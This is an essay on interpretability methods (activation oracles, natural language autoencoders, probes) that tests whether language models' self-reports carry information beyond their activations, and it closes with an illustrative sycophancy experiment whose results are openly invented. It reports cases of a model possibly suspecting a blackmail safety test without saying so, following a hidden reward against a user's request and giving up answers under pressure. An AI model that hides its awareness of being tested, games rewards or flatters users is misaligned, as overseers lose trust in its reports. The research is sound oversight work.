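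The reverse test used a verbalizer that had learned about the fictional people and a target that hadn't. An accurate description of the target should have contained none of these facts, but the trained verbalizer gave the "right" attribute 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. These answers came from the verbalizer, though some were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute seems to have had at most ten possible values.

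### Verbalizers that beat the text

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) responded with an *activation oracle*, a verbalizer trained on about a million examples of several kinds, including predicting the text before or after a given set of activations. They built their own version of the shuffled-biography test, with only a person's name in the input. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, before it learned the biographies, so neither the input nor the oracle contained the answers.

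The oracles for open models gave the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained verbalizer. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared a given attribute, so guessing would also get about 5%. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These results are good evidence that oracles can extract information that neither the text nor the oracles themselves contained. But the open target models could answer over 80% of such questions when asked directly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of the information the targets had.

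In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tested whether an oracle could explain why Qwen3 8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. Given activations from the last 50 tokens, the oracle scored 2.10 out of 5, higher than Qwen3 8B scored when it read the full text and answered the same question. With only the last token's activations, the oracle scored 1.26. A score of 2.10 is still low, and on a set of narrower tasks, oracles with extra training consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

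Activation oracles can also produce boilerplate. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles invented details when pushed to be specific. Bauer and colleagues found that one oracle tended to answer "No" when asked whether a model was being sycophantic. Its answers were 50% accurate, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases with an AUROC of 0.83. As with models that deny an injected concept, the probabilities contained information that the written answer left out.

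### A good reconstruction can contain false claims

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a verbalizer to describe an activation in words without giving it questions. A second model, the *reconstructor*, tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. On Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

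The descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word, though they are too short to copy all of a long text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with the full input would probably do well on all five of their main accuracy tests, so those tests can't show that the method adds anything beyond the text. The descriptions also contain many false claims about the input, such as naming a historical source that the text never mentions.

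Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5 7B. The verbalizer normally learns from summaries written by Claude before the main training. The researchers had Claude write false summaries, then trained the system as usual. The reconstructions explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as the 70% with normal summaries. But only 0.7% of the verbalizer's claims about the text were plausible, compared with 7.6% with normal summaries.

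This may be partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the input correctly. A verbalizer trained to describe only the end of the input reached 67%. A few correct words may therefore be enough to rebuild much of an activation, even if the rest of the description is false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that the reconstruction test rewards descriptions that identify an activation, whether or not they describe it correctly.

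*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that, on three open models, this training made descriptions more useful to a separate model that used them to make predictions, but also increased the number of unsupported claims in them. These descriptions can be informative without being true, as the company's "temporary headwinds" was.

### Probes compared with the question

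A probe has no knowledge of the world to add, but it can still repeat the input, for example by recognizing hard questions.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with four predictors based only on the question's words, its subject area, a rough difficulty label, and simple measures such as its length. The probes read the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it wrote anything. On 784 questions, a probe on Qwen3 1.7B predicted whether the answer would be correct 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best of the four predictors. On obscure questions alone, it was 2.5 points less accurate. Both differences were within the noise.

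This result does not hold for all small models. On two larger sets of trivia questions, the probe's advantage was 4.4 and 9.6 points for Qwen3 1.7B, but 24.9 and 21.3 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the advantage was only 5.8 points for Qwen3 4B on the first set. For Llama, the advantage remained at 20.8 and 17.7 points when Kazei left out the questions the model refused to answer. Kazei suggests that Llama's training may be responsible, because one stage taught the model to refuse questions it tended to get confidently wrong.

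The Llama probe may still be detecting something about the questions. A word count can't distinguish a famous singer from an obscure one unless their names recur in the data, but a language model may have been trained on thousands of mentions of the famous one. Adding other models' success rates on the same questions to the baseline would be useful.

Kazei's probes were better than the question-based predictors at distinguishing questions a model would refuse from those it would answer wrongly, by 7.4 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. But the Qwen probe seems to detect the first word of the reply. The ten tokens most strongly associated with its direction were versions of "as", and Qwen's refusals usually began "As of my knowledge cutoff". Steering along this direction made nearly all wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about 30% ended as refusals. Forcing the model to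 write the opening words had much the same effect. The probe therefore adds information beyond the question, but these results don't show that it detects the model's ignorance.

### Difficulty and the first words of reasoning

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows how much a probe's apparent contribution depends on the baseline it is compared with. The study used a looped model, which runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. It tested a probe on activations from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic questions, and included only replies that had not stated an answer by then. On the first set of questions, the probe's AUROC for predicting whether the eventual answer would be right was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the token probabilities.

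The paper then tested 1,164 new questions and gave the baseline more features, such as proof length and the number of facts and rules.

| Baseline | AUROC without activations | AUROC with activations |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 |
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.734 |

The gain from the activations fell from 0.153 to 0.053, and the 95% interval for the smaller gain includes zero. The method of combining the signals also changed between the two rows, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much of the probe's signal reflected difficulty. The drop still shows that someone who knew only the token probabilities would have greatly overestimated what the probe adds.

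Question difficulty can't explain differences between two replies to the same question. In 73 such pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline with question features.

However, a simple classifier that used only the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens did as well as the probe, at 75%. In most pairs, the model reached the wrong answer sooner than the right one, and the probe worked mainly on those pairs. It may have detected early signs that the model was rushing, which were also visible in the text. On school mathematics problems, the probe chose the right answer in only 53% of pairs, which is consistent with chance.

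### When the report and the reading disagree

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in an answer, and a probe estimates a 40% chance that the answer is correct. If the probe mainly detects hard questions, the disagreement may mean only that the question is hard. The model could still have good reason to be confident in this answer.

Verbalizers raise the same problem. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair. It did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizer produced the description "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Opus 4.6 may have suspected a test without saying so. Alternatively, its activations may have represented only the features of the story, and the verbalizer, which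 is itself a copy of the model, may have concluded from them that the scenario was constructed.

The activation reading can also miss information. Across many runs of this test, the verbalizer detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. But even readings next to the written suspicion failed to mention it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found a similar failure in oracles trained on the activations of a model with a hidden word. These oracles rarely recovered the word.

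A disagreement therefore doesn't show whether the self-report or the reading is wrong. Several checks would help:

- **Give another model only the text.** If it also concludes that the blackmail story is a test, the verbalizer's description is weak evidence about what Opus 4.6 suspected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that more realistic prompts generally led to fewer readings of suspicion, but a model that read only the prompts might have reacted the same way.
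- **Change the activations and keep the prompt.** The researchers steered Opus 4.6 towards and away from a direction associated with being tested. Readings of suspicion rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations they sampled for this test. This is better evidence that the readings depend on the activations, although steering can also change the model's replies.
- **Plant something that only the target knows.** If the verbalizer can't find a fact or state that researchers put there, its failure to mention suspicion means little.
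- **Repeat the reading.** Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that agreement among twenty sampled answers gave the best-calibrated confidence for free-text descriptions. In Bauer and colleagues' test with secret words, keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. Agreement can't rule out a mistake that the oracle makes every time.
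- **See which one predicts what the model does.** In another experiment, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when a user asked for odd ones, because the prompt said that even numbers earned a reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description, converted the edit into a steering direction and applied it to the model. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often. Its answers never mentioned the reward, so here the reading contained something that affected its behaviour and that its own words left out.

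## A complete test of a self-report against an activation reading

A chatbot sometimes changes its answer when a user disagrees. Researchers could ask the model beforehand how firmly it holds the answer, then test whether its reply helps them predict a change when they already have log-probabilities and a probe score. This case is convenient because a change of answer, unlike happiness, is easy to observe. The following test is an illustration with invented results.

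### From the first answer to the outcome

The researchers take an open model, whose activations they can record, and 3,300 multiple-choice questions. For each question:

1. The model chooses an answer. The researchers record the answer's log-probability and read the probe at its last token.
2. In a copy of the conversation, the *report branch*, they ask the model to say in two or three sentences how firmly it holds the answer and what might change its mind.
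3. In another copy, the *disagreement branch*, the user writes "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and asks for a final letter.
4. In the *control branch*, the user only asks for a final letter.

The outcome is whether the final letter in the disagreement branch differs from the first answer, whichever of the two is correct.

The probe reading comes first because asking the model about its state can change the reading. Separate branches keep the account from affecting the outcome, since a model that has just written that it is certain may be more likely to keep its answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) similarly measured a model's confidence without leaving it any memory of the judgement, which is impossible with people. It also found that Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the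 time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible, so every branch should show the first answer.

Companies have no separate branches. If managers publish a gloomy account, customers and lenders may react to it and help make it come true.

The user's message comes from *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), where the models could reply freely, which made their replies harder to grade. For example, "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains the correct original answer, Mars. Software that only searched for the correct answer therefore underestimated, by 18 to 24 percentage points, how often models gave it up. One model also dropped its answer without choosing another in 8.2% of cases, and the other did so in 1.4%. Asking for a letter avoids most of these problems, and researchers can count replies without a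 letter separately.

A model may also change its answer just because someone asked again. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measures this with a control that deletes only the user's disagreement. If the self-report predicts answer changes equally well with and without the disagreement, it probably reflects an unstable answer rather than how the model responds to disagreement.

The result would apply only to this wording. Huang and Zhang found that, on moral questions, the ranking of models under messages stating the opposite opinion was almost unrelated to their ranking under messages that only disputed the answer. A fairly confident opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed answers by 38 points, but a mild challenge raised it by only 5. The researchers should therefore repeat the test with a message such as "I think it's C."

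### The predictors

To turn the account into a number, the researchers use a *reader*, another language model that sees the question, the first answer and the account. It estimates the chance that the model will change its answer, from 0 to 100. They then fit a logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁L + b₂S + b₃P + b₄R

Here p is the predicted probability of a change, L is the log-probability of the first answer, S is the share of 20 repeated runs that gave a different answer, P is the probe score and R is the reader's estimate. If b₄ is 0.04, an estimate 25 points higher adds 1 to the left side, which would raise the predicted probability from 40% to 64%.

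The baseline includes both L and S. It includes S because *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that most models switched to a user's suggestion more often on questions where their repeated answers varied. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7% of the time when all 100 earlier runs had agreed, and 77% of the time when they hadn't. Without S, the account could seem to add information when it only reports uncertainty that anyone can measure by rerunning the question.

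The researchers train the probe on 1,000 questions, fit the regressions on another 1,000, and test them on the remaining 1,300. In a pilot by Aamir and Bin Adil, a probe for whether the model gave way to the user had an AUROC of 0.81 on the conversations used to build it but only 0.53 on new questions. With more data, the best result on new questions was 0.58. The same method detected whether the user had disagreed at all with an AUROC of 1, so it could find a direction when there was a clear one. These were very small models, but the result is a reason to report how well the probe does by itself, because adding information to a probe that performs near chance is an easy test for a self-report.

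The researchers fit the regression four times, leaving out P, R or both, and get these invented results:

| Signals | Accuracy | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predict no change) | 60.0% | 0.971 |
| Baseline | 68.0% | 0.880 |
| Baseline and account | 71.5% | 0.845 |
| Baseline and probe | 73.0% | 0.820 |
| Baseline, probe and account | 76.0% | 0.780 |

The account adds 3.0 points of accuracy and 0.040 bits to the baseline and probe combined, while the probe adds 4.5 points and 0.065 bits to the baseline and account combined.

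A gain over a good probe would be more interesting than a gain over the baseline alone, which would not be very surprising. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that stated confidence helped predict whether four models would abstain, even after accounting for log-probability and question difficulty.

Asking for the account after the disagreement would be too late to predict anything, and the account might not reveal much. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) found that repeated assertions could make models switch away from correct answers, but no model's average stated confidence changed by more than 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings may still have been useful for individual answers, because rises and falls can cancel out in an average.

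### How many questions the test needs

The two predictors face the same questions, so only questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose there are 15% of these. For a gain of 3 points, the predictor with the account must be the right one on 9% of all questions and the wrong one on 6%. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed, which here becomes

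N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 1,300

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size. The term 0.15 − 0.03² is the variance of the difference in correctness on one question.

In the invented results, adding the account corrects 117 wrong predictions and makes 78 correct ones wrong. The net gain is 39 out of 1,300 predictions, or 3.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 5.1. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired predictions like these, gives a p-value of about 0.005.

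Smaller tests can miss a real gain. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives the example of a 2-point gain between two systems that differ in correctness on 10% of cases. A test with 500 cases would detect that gain about a quarter of the time, and one with 2,000 cases nearly 80% of the time.

Asking each question twice with different wordings adds less evidence than asking twice as many questions, because the results for one question tend to be alike. Kotawala multiplies the required number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of cases (here, conversations) per question and ICC is the correlation between their results. With two wordings and a correlation of 0.4, the researchers would need 1,820 conversations from 910 questions.

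Researchers should also report the gain in bits, with an interval from resampling the questions. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports a probe's gain over a text baseline with an interval, though in AUROC rather than bits. For a model with 4 billion parameters, a predictor based on text features had an AUROC of 0.778, and the probe added 0.037 (interval 0.034 to 0.040). The probe alone had an AUROC of about 0.81, so its contribution would have looked much larger without the text baseline.

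### A control for each rival explanation

The 3-point gain could have several causes other than the model's information about its own state, and each control in the table tests for one of them. The last column shows invented results. For the first four controls, these are gains in accuracy over the baseline and probe.

| Control | Change to the test | Result that would count against the account | Invented result |
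|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous report | The reader sees "I chose B, so B is my answer" | The gain stays the same, so the reader was judging the question | 0.4 points |
| Outsider's report | Another model writes the account from the question and answer | The gain stays the same, so the account contains nothing specific to the model | 1.8 points |
| Shuffled report | Cases with similar log-probabilities swap reader's estimates | A gain remains, so the procedure has a fault, such as repeated questions | −0.1 points |
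| Input-only predictor | The baseline also includes a prediction from the text and from other models' behaviour | The gain disappears, so the account only identifies questions on which models tend to give way | 1.2 points |
| Changed state | Steering changes the activations while the question and first answer stay fixed | The model changes its answer more often, but its accounts stay the same | Both change |

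The researchers shuffle the reader's estimates rather than the accounts, because a reader would notice if an account was about a different question. They repeat the shuffle many times to see how large a gain can arise by chance.

An outsider's account could predict a model's behaviour well in practice. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models how often they would abandon correct answers in different subjects when a user disagreed. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject. When models saw the exact questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.37 on average. Their predictions about AI systems in general correlated with it at 0.43, and the other models' actual behaviour at 0.67.

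The self-predictions still had a correlation of 0.21 with the models' behaviour after accounting for how other models behaved. Blandfort and Pawar had not planned this analysis, and they note that such a gain could come from reading the questions well, without any self-knowledge. They also tested average rates for whole subjects, and a model may not know how often it gives way on chemistry but still give a useful account of one chemistry answer it has just produced.

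The probe also needs the input-only control. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), a probe that detects agreement with the user's wrong answer outperformed a text baseline by 15.2% in Llama 8B, but the text baseline outperformed the probe by 8.7% in Falcon-H1R.

In the invented results, another model's account provides 1.8 of the 3.0 points gained, so more than half of the gain isn't specific to the model. The model's own account does 1.2 points better than the other model's, and also adds 1.2 points to a baseline that includes the input-only predictor. But 1,300 questions are too few to establish an advantage this small. If the two predictors still differed in correctness on 15% of questions, the researchers would need about 8,200 questions. A test that can show an account helps may therefore need to be much larger to show that the account contains privileged information.

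### Rerunning the case with a different state

To find a steering direction, the researchers use the probe's training questions. They take the average activations for answers the model later changed and subtract the average for answers it kept. They add this direction at the last token of the first answer and stop steering before they copy the conversation, so any effect has to reach the report and disagreement branches through the stored activations. They also try random directions of the same size, since almost any large disturbance might make a model less steady.

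Steering can strongly affect similar decisions. In their abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence on the same 500 questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of them at one extreme and 7.0% at the other.

Suppose steering raises the rate of changed answers from 40% to 52% and the reader's average estimate from 38 to 47, while random directions have almost no effect. The model's accounts then depend on something that also affects its behaviour, and the question can't explain the change. If only the answers changed, the accounts would be missing this influence, even if they helped to predict differences between questions. If only the accounts changed, steering would have affected how the model describes itself but not its behaviour. Even if both changed, the researchers should check that steering hasn't made the model hesitant about everything,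 for example by asking how sure it is that Paris is in France.

Researchers can also compare repeated runs of the same question without steering the model. If the model reasons before it answers, it may reach the same answer in different ways, and it may keep that answer in one run and drop it in another. If researchers can use the model's accounts to tell such runs apart, the question's difficulty can't be the reason, because it is the same in every run.

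Researchers who study companies can do neither, because nobody can rerun GameStop's 2011 with different customers.

### Deciding which signals to keep

"Yes" in the table means the 95% interval for the gain in accuracy is above zero. "No" means the interval rules out a gain of 3 points. If the interval does neither, the researchers need more questions.

| Does the account add to the baseline and probe? | Does the probe add to the baseline and account? | Conclusion |
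|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Each contains something the other lacks, so use both |
| Yes | No | The account covers what this probe detects, so use the account and try to build a better probe |
| No | Yes | The probe covers what the account contains, so use the probe |
| No | No, but each adds to the baseline alone | They contain much the same information, so use the cheaper one |
| No | No, and neither adds to the baseline alone | Neither is useful for this outcome |

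The last two rows show why the researchers also have to test each signal against the baseline alone. If the account and the probe both reflected the same hesitation, neither would add anything to the other, and someone who tested only whether each signal improved on the other might discard both.

The invented results belong in the first row. If the probe had made the account redundant, it could still help people who can't record activations. For them, the relevant gain is the 3.5 points the account adds to the baseline. They might do nearly as well with an outsider's account from another chatbot.
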